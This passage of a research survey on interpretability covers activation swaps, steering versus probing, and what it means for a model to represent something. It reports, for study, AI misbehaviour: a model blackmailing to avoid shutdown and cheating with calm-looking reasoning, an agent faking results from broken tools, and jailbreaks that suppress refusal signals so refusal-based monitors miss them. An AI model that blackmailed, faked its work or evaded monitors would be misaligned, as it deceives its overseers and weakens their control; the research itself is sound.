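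Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence introduces two people and breaks off just as one gives something to the other, so the model has to supply the receiver's name. The researchers swapped activations between versions that introduce the two names in opposite order, which should make the model answer with the giver's name. Distributed alignment search learned one direction inside layer 8's small network (the MLP) and another in the running sum after that layer. An earlier study of the circuit for this task had found that this MLP contributes little.

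The table shows the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average. The figure in brackets is the share of answers that flipped.

| What they swapped | MLP | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
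| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the running sum, the three swaps had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel. Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The search found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry. They also show that a direction everyone accepts would fail the test. In the copying network, the direction of the last hidden value carries the signal, but when its disconnected part is removed, a swap along what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

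The calculation is right, but its result reflects the example more than the test. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction. If we rescale what is left of each direction to length 1, as the definition of a swap requires, both give 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction is connected to it, and the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. In GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, the results for the two locations differed greatly.

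Wu and colleagues also consider an accuracy of 4% a failure to find anything. They point out that the log-odds measure can show a 50% reduction when the probability of the right name falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. That is true, but GPT-2 starts from average odds of about 33 to 1, which a 46.7% reduction in log-odds lowers to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three such components together would reverse the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may fit only that pair. This criticism is fair, but it does not affect the experiment with names, in which the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates.

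The two sides largely agree about GPT-2 itself. In their own replication, Wu and colleagues got about 70% in the running sum and 4% in the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two sides still disagree about how to describe a swap that works through a dormant direction. This matters for claims that a model uses a signal, because such a swap shows what the network could respond to, not what it ordinarily relies on. Swapping the whole activation is a simple check. If that does nothing while swapping along the learned direction has a large effect, the claim that the model uses that direction needs further evidence.

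Makelov and colleagues concede that their conclusion assumes MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units. In the copying network, choosing different coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal.

### Any algorithm, any network

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that limit and proved that a perfect mapping then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The proof needs four more assumptions:

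- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The reason is similar to Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations hold as much information as the sentence. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and produce an edited activation that leads to the desired answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

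Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using reversible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to identify who receives something, and the proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Rotations and similar linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

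Flexible mappings can also change conclusions about where a network computes something. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on equal and unequal pairs. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the comparisons in a separate form there, but accuracy was close to perfect in every layer when the maps were nonlinear.

The best reply to Sutter and colleagues comes from one of their own experiments, in which the mapping had low accuracy on test sentences containing names absent from its training data. The perfect scores therefore depended on familiar names, and testing the mappings on new material, as Wu and colleagues had asked, would have revealed this. Such a test would not catch every error, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction kept its effect on new names. It also does not justify preferring linear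 maps. Sutter and colleagues find that preference natural because linear maps' scores follow the model's real performance more closely, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

Interchange intervention accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated class of mappings. The claim "The model represents the order of the names, with an accuracy of 0.9" is therefore incomplete. Readers can assess it if they also know that a rotation with one swapped dimension reached 0.9 on unseen names in a given layer, and that the same kind of rotation reached, say, 0.1 on a copy of the model with random weights.

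### Readable in two places, used in one

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) combines probes and swaps to study values that a model needs but never outputs. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To do this, it had to identify the country from the city, since the text doesn't name the country.

At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole activation there with one from a prompt about another country had no effect through layer 20. At the city's token, swapping only the subspace for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Swapping the whole activation did so in 85%, and swapping a random subspace never did. The country was therefore decodable at both tokens,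 but the model used it only at the city's token, a difference that the claim "the model represents the country" leaves out.

Arithmetic is harder, because a probe that seems to decode a sum may be decoding the numbers that go into it. Shalev Merin tested how far copies of the inputs spread by using minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Ten versions of a word problem differed only in one digit, and subtracting their average activation removed everything they shared. Using what remained, a probe could identify the digit at the end of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97 in the model Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached only 0.15 to 0.23, where chance is 0.10, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a value is absent. Even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence could be decoded.

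Copied information can also make a swap misleading, much as Kumar and colleagues feared. In 30% of pairs of two-step sums given to Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the subspace for the intermediate result changed the value the model later wrote. But that subspace overlapped with the one for a digit copied from the question. When Shalev Merin excluded the overlap, the figure fell to 2%.

The least settled case is Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers up to four times before it answers. It solved problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, such as adding 30 stickers to 30 and then using 13, without writing the intermediate sum. Just before the last digit of the answer, its activations carried a faint signal of *a* + *b* that copies of the inputs could not explain, and the signal changed to *a* − *b* when the problem changed from addition to subtraction. After Shalev Merin removed the input copies and the answer,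 the signal accounted for under 1% of the remaining variation. It could also have been the finished answer with *c* added back, which equals *a* + *b*.

Swapping this signal changed the digit Ouro wrote to the predicted one in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random subspace and 91% for the answer's subspace. Shalev Merin calls it unresolved whether Ouro uses the signal. When a model was known to use a value with a signal this faint, swaps of this kind had detected it only in small models trained from scratch. The 4% could therefore mean that Ouro hardly uses the sum or that the swap was too weak to show that it does.

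## Does a direction that predicts behaviour also control it?

A swap gives the model a value that it produced on another input. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations and chooses how strongly to add it. A negative strength pushes the activations the opposite way. A large strength can push them far outside the range that real text produces, so a result at a single strength is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore plot a dose curve, which shows the behaviour at several strengths.

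### Reading a dose curve

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, give a clear example of a direction that both detects a behaviour and controls it. When they asked Gemma 2 2B for JSON, a format for structured data, it always wrapped the data in code-block markers. They then steered the model along a direction that favours JSON's opening brace over such a marker. Every reply still had the markers at steering strengths below 2.5, and none did above 3.5. The JSON remained valid and the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect. The direction also separated activations with and without the markers.

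Random directions sometimes change behaviour too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so in one model nearly a third of the effect could have come simply from disturbing the model.

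Strong enough steering will damage any model, so researchers also measure something that steering should leave alone. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far steering shifted next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared directions only at strengths where this side effect was equal. Bajwa and Poesio had a language model rate the coherence of steered replies from 1 to 10. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along deception directions in role-play scenarios, the two extreme strengths mostly damaged the text, with coherence falling to 2.96 and 4.12. Rated deception never moved more than 1.3 points from its starting value of 6.7.

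The same steering strength can be a weak push along one direction and a strong push along another. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features from sparse autoencoders need different strengths to produce the same effect, and that their geometry partly predicts which ones need more (a rank correlation of up to −0.546). Bajwa and Poesio make strengths comparable by defining a strength of 1 as the push that moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

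A dose curve also depends on which behaviour the researchers measure. Bajwa and Poesio steered a model with their best direction for high-stakes situations, at a strength of 2. The model's yes-or-no verdict about whether a conversation was high-stakes shifted by 1.34 times the usual gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. But when the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, their rating for high-stakes content rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

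### Why the best probe can be a poor lever

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses the term "predict/control discrepancy" for a mismatch between the best direction for predicting a behaviour and the best direction for steering it. In its hypothetical example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's activation to the current word's. The sum has two toxicity directions, one for each word. Let *c* be the toxicity score for the current word and *p* the score for the previous word.

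Suppose a researcher trains a probe on prompts that end in a harmless word such as "the". In these prompts *c* is always 0, so the probe can use only *p*, but it may still predict well whether the text will turn toxic. Suppose also that the toxicity of the model's next word depends on the sum 0.9*c* + 0.1*p*. Lowering *p* by 1 then reduces the sum by only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for *c*. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that their analysis is speculative.

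The best probe can be a poor choice for steering even if the model uses exactly the quantity that the probe computes. The erasure example with length and honesty shows why. The first entry holds a reply's length relative to the average, and the second holds the same number plus 1 for deception or minus 1 for honesty. With three lengths, the activations are:

| | Short | Average | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
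| Deceptive | (−3, −2) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Honest | (−3, −4) | (0, −1) | (3, 2) |

A probe that subtracts the first entry from the second gives every deceptive reply a score of 1 and every honest reply a score of −1, so its AUROC is 1. The deceptive replies average (0, 1) and the honest replies average (0, −1), so the direction between the averages uses only the second entry. This direction has an AUROC of only 0.67 as a detector, because length varies more than honesty does.

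For steering, the order reverses, and (0, 2) works better than the probe's direction, (−1, 1). Adding (0, 2) to the honest reply of average length turns (0, −1) into (0, 1), the activation of a deceptive reply of that length. Adding the probe's direction instead gives (−1, 0). This raises the probe's score to 1, as intended, but also changes the length entry from 0 to −1. If later layers use that entry, the push will alter the reply's length as well as its honesty.

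Sadeghi and Becker tested this on real models with a series of directions, ranging from ones that correct for variation within each class, as the subtraction in the example does, to the plain difference between class averages. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between averages. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was.

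The gap varied by concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between averages when their side effects were equal, compared with 99% to 111% for sentiment. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best detector for deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference between averages gave the best steering direction. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. They suspect the reversal comes partly from their sycophancy data, in which the honest and sycophantic replies differ mainly in the last word.

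### Harmful, or about to be refused?

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Other researchers often took this direction to represent harmfulness too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmfulness has its own direction.

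They compared activations at two places in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. Removing those markers makes a model refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms there. At each place they located two clusters, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked where the model's mistakes fell:

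| | End of the instruction | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | nearer the harmful cluster | nearer the accepted cluster |
| Harmless but refused | nearer the harmless cluster | nearer the refused cluster |

The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. The difference between the cluster centres gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between these directions was only around 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

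Shared wording could explain why harmful requests cluster together, so the steering results are stronger evidence. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

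This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction. It produces refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, so it cannot simply promote words of refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along it leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but "No" is a word of refusal. In their example, adding the refusal direction to a question about bomb-making also gives "No", which is the wrong answer. The direction may promote that word regardless of whether the model judges the request harmful. In a discussion below the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers agrees that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words directly. Asking the model to answer "A" or "B" would be a fairer test.

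"The model represents harm" can therefore mean that its activations encode either that a request is harmful or that a refusal is coming. The difference matters most for jailbreaks, because Zhao and colleagues found that some of them suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. A monitor that tracks the refusal signal would miss these. Their detector, which uses the harmfulness signal, correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. They single out persuasion as a category where their detector did particularly well. *HARC* (2026) extracts the same pair of directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

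Even the harmfulness direction may be several directions. Zhao and colleagues report that it varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent.

### Steering deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed kind, the prompt included an instruction to deceive. In the spontaneous kind, the prompt included only a motive. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory that will face heavy fines if it reports an injury. Luikham computed steering directions for each kind by subtracting the average activation for honest replies from the average for deceptive ones.

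The table shows a judge model's ratings of how fabricated the replies were, from 0 to 100, when Luikham steered the model on prompts that did not instruct it to deceive. Coherence ratings are in brackets.

| Source of the direction | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, last prompt token | 6.2 (100) | 61.4 (99) | 84.8 (97) | 78.7 (95) |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | 6.2 (100) | 36.2 (98) | 45.9 (93) | 29.0 (68) |
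| Spontaneous, reply tokens | 6.2 (100) | 28.5 (98) | 40.8 (95) | 47.8 (86) |
| Six random directions | | 4.2–7.1 | 3.9–7.3 | 3.4–7.4 |

The random directions show that disturbance alone does not explain the rise. Testing only one strength can also mislead, because in the second row the fabrication score falls along with coherence at 1.5. The damage at high strengths may be worse than the table suggests. On a sample of degraded replies, Luikham's coherence ratings averaged 24, while the judge's averaged 50.

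Detection and control differed most clearly in which tokens gave the best results. For spontaneous deception, probes on the reply tokens had an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.604 for probes on the last prompt token. The last prompt token worked better for steering against omission, the withholding of relevant facts. Its direction lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 14.0 at a strength of −1. The lowest score with the direction from the reply tokens was 37.4, at −0.5, and at −1.5 the score rose to 75.4 as coherence fell to 56. The probes and the steering directions came from different layers and different calculations, so this comparison does not test the same direction for both detection and control. The difference in layers is unlikely to explain the result, however, because probes on the last prompt token were also close to chance in the layers that Luikham steered.

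Luikham also reports that probes transfer better from spontaneous to instructed deception, while steering directions transfer better from instructed to spontaneous deception. The steering result was mixed, though. On prompts without an instruction, the direction from instructed deception was better at inducing fabrication, but the direction from spontaneous deception was better at inducing omission (87.8 against 75.5 at a strength of 1).

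Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, steered agents before they had deceived anyone. Their agent, built on Qwen3 14B, met an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file, and either reported it or faked the result. A detector predicted which it would do from activations before the step that revealed it, with an AUROC of 0.894. A version that ignored the last seven steps before that one scored 0.904. When the detector flagged a run, the researchers steered the agent towards honesty.

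Without steering, half of the 500 test runs were honest. The honest rate peaked at 71.6% at a steering strength of 2.0, where 27.0% of runs were deceptive and 1.4% were invalid. At 2.5, fewer runs were deceptive, but more were invalid and fewer were honest. Measuring only deception would have made 2.5 look better than 2.0.

At 2.0, the detector flagged 264 runs. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 invalid. Of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. Li, Guo and colleagues compare these results with unsteered runs but not with random directions. If a push reset each flagged run to honest or deceptive with equal chance, it would turn 108 deceptive runs honest and 24 honest runs deceptive, and the honest rate would still rise to 66.8%. Nothing suggests that a random push would act like a coin toss, but because most flagged runs were deceptive, almost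 any reshuffling would raise the honest rate.

The detector was a trained neural network that compared a run with honest and deceptive examples, while the steering direction was a difference between averages. The experiment shows that the agent's activations can be used both to predict and to control its behaviour, but not that the agent relies on whatever the detector picks up.

Suppressing deception can also be much easier than inducing it. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3 4B a secret word to keep hidden, and counted a refusal to reveal it as deception. Turning down ten features linked to secrecy made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Turning them up made it hide the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden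 it, which is the opposite of the effect expected from the features' labels. They tested only one strength, so the increase may have been too large.

### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Developers have begun to both read and steer internal signals in their own safety research. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies directions in Claude for concepts such as desperation and calm. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, it did so in 22% of unsteered runs, according to Blockchain News, and much more often when researchers added the "desperate" direction. Adding that direction also increased cheating on tasks, while adding the "calm" direction reduced it. The Decoder reports that the steered model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and calm.

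This suggests that an internal monitor could catch states that leave no trace in the text. The evidence is only indirect, because the researchers induced the desperation themselves, whereas a monitor would have to detect it when it arose on its own.

*Gemotions*, an outside replication on Gemma 4 31B, found much smaller effects. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition, differences of three to five points could easily be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

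### Control without explanation

Adding a direction for tyres to the car dealer's chatbot could stop it disclosing the gearbox fault because it now talks about tyres. This could happen with a smooth dose curve, no effect from random directions, and coherent replies. Yet the tyre direction may play no part when the chatbot hides the fault without this intervention.

A successful steering experiment shows that researchers can use a direction to change a model's behaviour. It supports a claim such as "adding this direction at these layers and this strength raises fabrication from 6 to 85 on these prompts". It doesn't show that the model normally computes with that direction, because adding it may work by changing the subject or, as with some swaps, through a pathway that is usually inactive.

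On Bajwa and Poesio's scale, an effect at a strength of 1 or below involves a change no larger than the usual difference between the two classes. An effect that appears only at several times that strength is weaker evidence about ordinary processing. Erasing the direction and checking whether the behaviour becomes less common would also help show whether the direction controls it.

### Detection without control

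A detector can be useful even if steering along its direction fails. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe told them apart with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the class averages also separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. Amplifying a feature that responds to unfamiliar names up to 50-fold did not change how often the model refused.

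An operator could still use the probe to hold back answers about things that don't exist, if its error rates on realistic questions were low enough. Many of the names in this test were obviously invented, and a simple measure of the name's word vector, taken before any processing, already classified 83% of the names correctly. A proper test of the probe would need harder questions rather than more steering.

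Failed steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal either, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, strength or direction. Galeone and colleagues also built a detection direction from words that typically open cautious and confident answers. They then rotated it by 15 degrees (a cosine of 0.97 with the original) towards a direction that produces refusals. Refusals on questions about invented but plausible facts rose from 13% to 60%.

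## Is representation itself a matter of degree?

Researchers can grade how strong a signal is, how good their evidence for it is, and how widely a result holds, but representation itself may be all or nothing. When a direction detects deception well but barely controls it, or works on one dataset and fails on the next, the measurements may be partial even though the model does not "partly represent" deception.

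Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, though the word "representation" can refer to either. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the distinction with an image classifier. The vehicle is whatever inside the network does the representing, such as a direction in its activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, and the post asks whether a vision model represents dogs or "just fluffy looking things". How well a probe can read a vehicle is clearly a matter of degree, but it is less clear that content is.

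### Three criteria and how to test them

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. By these criteria, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

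Suppose BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding tests each criterion with probes:

- **Information:** Train a probe for parts of speech. The criterion holds if the probe's average loss on new examples is below a chosen threshold.
- **Use:** Take sentences that BERT judges correctly. Edit the activations so that part-of-speech probes become less certain, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. If BERT's judgements get worse in the expected way, it was using the information.
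- **Misrepresentation:** Take a sentence that BERT gets wrong. Edit the activation so that the probes move towards the correct part of speech, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activation misrepresented the word.

The edit that tests whether the model uses the information can be gentler than the erasure in amnesic probing, because it only has to make the probes less certain, not reduce them to chance accuracy.

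Ideally, these tests would cover every probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read the property, and every other property that an edit might disturb. Real experiments check a few of each. In the 2023 version of the paper, Harding concluded that this makes representation itself "a matter of degree", and counted that as a virtue of the account. In a later version, Harding says instead that the support an experiment gives to a claim is a matter of degree. The later version is right on this point. A researcher who checks five probes instead of fifty knows less about whether her edit worked, but this doesn't make BERT represent nouns any less.

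### Is the possibility of error necessary?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the information criterion but replaces the other two. Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Someone who finds their way with a map of Toronto exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary.

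For Harding, activations represent a property relative to a stated task. Yetman objects that representation then explains too little. Having a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. The two accounts would differ on the car dealer's chatbot. One of its signals controlled whether it hid faults in cars but did nothing when a model falsified a financial report. On Harding's account, that signal could represent deception relative to the task of selling cars. Yetman's conditions give no reason to say it represents deception, because the behaviour it enables is not robust across kinds of deception. It might represent something narrower, such as defects in goods.

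Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who stays on the highways does well with a map that is wrong about all the side streets, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. These examples show that misrepresentation need not cause failure. But Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and the driver's map meets it because it contains errors.

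Without some notion of error, it is also hard to say what a signal represents. According to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), if "represents" means only "carries information about", a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once. Yetman's other conditions narrow the options but still leave it unclear whether a deception probe that fires on an honest article about fraud has picked up a mistake by the model or a correct signal about the topic. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the criterion more modestly, as a test that a theory of content should pass rather than as something that determines content.

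### Which dimensions come in degrees?

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain activity. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sorts their findings along four dimensions. In its example, researchers look for brain activity that represents how ripe an apple is. Let *s* be ripeness, *r* the neural response and *n* another feature, such as colour. As before, *H* is uncertainty and *I* is mutual information.

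- Sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*)/*H*(*s*). This is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*)/*H*(*r*). This is the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains.
- Invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*)/*H*(*r* | *s*). This is 1 if colour makes no difference to the response among apples of the same ripeness.
- Functionality is whether later processes, such as the decision to eat the apple, get their information about ripeness from this response.

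Sensitivity, specificity and invariance all run from 0 to 1. (The first two terms do not have their medical meanings here.) Functionality is causal, so correlations cannot settle it, but it can also vary in degree, since stimulating or disabling the neurons may change behaviour a little or a lot.

A low score on one of these scales does not make the content partial. Pohl and colleagues mention people who are bad at telling trees apart. Such a person is often wrong when she takes a tree for a beech, so her representation has low sensitivity to beeches. But being a beech may be the feature to which it is most sensitive, and her judgement, though unreliable, is wholly about beeches.

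### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal signal for truth is enough like a belief to deserve the name. They give four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** The signal is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** It gives the same verdict on paraphrases and the opposite verdict on a negation, and it also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
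- **Uniformity:** The same way of decoding it works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** It influences the model's output in the way a belief would.

They treat all four requirements as scales, and the better a signal scores, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They also write that a signal must satisfy the requirements to count, but they set no minimum score for any of them. Scores can also depend heavily on the data. In their earlier tests, probes for truth were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

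Uniformity is an unusual scale because it depends on the researchers' tools. Suppose a model marks truth along one direction for cities and another for numbers. It scores low today, but it would score high if somebody worked out how to predict the right direction for each subject, even though the model hadn't changed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this because they want their standards to capture both what goes on inside a model and how useful it is for people to speak of its beliefs. Their scales therefore only weakly support the view that a model itself can represent something to a degree.

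### The case for degrees

All these accounts rely on continuous quantities and offer no convincing place to draw a line. Harding's test for information needs a threshold for the probe's loss, but Harding does not say where to set it. In Harding's view, how strong the evidence must be to call something a representation depends on the researcher's explanatory interests. Yetman's information condition has a natural line, at zero, but it excludes very little because, as Yetman notes, almost everything correlates with almost everything else. Yetman relies on the other conditions to rule out trivial cases. Tests for use also lack a clear threshold. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.8 points more than random removal did. If that is enough to show use, it is hard to say why a drop of 2 or 0.5 points would not be.

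*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites evidence that memorised answers gradually give way to general algorithms as a network trains. There may therefore be no single training step at which the network begins to represent the quantities that such an algorithm uses.

A blurred boundary does not by itself show that content comes in degrees. A stop sign may be so faded that few drivers can read it and fewer obey it, but it still fully means "stop". However, convention fixes that meaning regardless of what drivers do, and nothing comparable fixes what a direction in a network represents. If a direction's content depends on information and use, and both come in degrees, someone who holds that content is all or nothing has to explain what else determines it.

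The view that representation comes in degrees also faces two problems. First, a graded measure of information is not necessarily a graded measure of representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can carry a great deal of information about something without representing it. Second, representation can be measured on several scales. If one signal of deception is accurate but works in few contexts, and another is less accurate but works everywhere, there is no single answer to how much the model represents deception until someone decides how to weigh accuracy against range.

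### Half of deception, or all of something else?

Before concluding that a representation only partly encodes one property, researchers should check whether it fully encodes another. Pohl and colleagues give the example of apples. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing a variety that can be ripe while green.

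Deception and text about lying could overlap in the same way. Suppose a researcher has 100 replies from the car dealer's chatbot, half of them deceptive:

| | About lying | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 40 (such as "I would never lie to you about a gearbox") | 10 (such as praise for the new tyres) |
| Honest | 10 (such as an explanation of odometer fraud) | 40 (such as the car's service history) |

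She finds two signals in the activations. Signal A is on whenever the reply is about lying and off otherwise. Signal B is on for 80% of the deceptive replies and 20% of the honest ones, whatever the topic. These are their scores:

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for deception | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity to deception | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Specificity to deception | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sensitivity to text about lying | 1.00 | 0.10 |
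| Sensitivity to deception among replies on the same topic | 0 | 0.25 |
| Invariance to topic, given deception | 0 | 1.00 |

The two signals are identical on the first three rows, so a researcher who measured only these would say that both partly represent deception, and to the same degree. That would be misleading for A, because the other rows show that it carries no information about deception among replies on the same topic, yet tracks text about lying without error. As far as information goes, A is better described as representing text about lying, which overlaps with deception, than as partly representing deception.

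The two descriptions lead to different predictions. In a new set where deceptive and honest replies are equally likely to be about lying, A would classify only 50% correctly, while B would still classify 80% correctly. If the original proportions were reversed, so that most of the honest replies were about lying and most of the deceptive ones were not, A would fall to 20%. An operator who thought of A as a weak deception detector might try to improve it by averaging it over more tokens, but this would not help. The deception probes that fired on nearly every recital of a made-up excuse may be more like A than B, because their errors clustered in particular kinds of text.

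Content also depends on what the model does with a signal, which Harding's test for misrepresentation can help show. The researcher could turn A off while the chatbot honestly explains odometer fraud. If A normally helps the chatbot stay on the subject of lying, the explanation should get worse, which would mean that A was correctly on. If A normally makes the chatbot evasive, the explanation should become more forthcoming. That would be a reason to say that A represents a need to conceal something and misrepresented this reply. The chatbot would then have an unreliable representation with a definite content, like the person who is bad at identifying trees.

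### How far to take the second reading

Redefining a signal's content can always eliminate its errors. Signal B makes 20 mistakes in the 100 replies, but it would make none if its content were "deceptive, except for these ten replies, or one of those ten honest ones". Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, after work by Jerry Fodor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the problem of explaining how a representation can have a definite content when cases of error also cause it. For example, a brain state that responds to dogs and occasionally to a fox at dusk may represent dogs and misrepresent the fox, or it may represent "dog or fox at dusk" and be correct in both cases.

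*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the same choice in neural networks. Suppose a network almost always behaves as though it compares two inputs and stores whether they are the same, but it treats one unequal pair as equal. It may be misrepresenting that pair, or it may be perfectly carrying out a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. The paper suggests that the simpler algorithm can be the better explanation even though it fits less exactly, for instance because it predicts more. On this view, a network can misrepresent something only if researchers sometimes have good reason to prefer the less accurate description.

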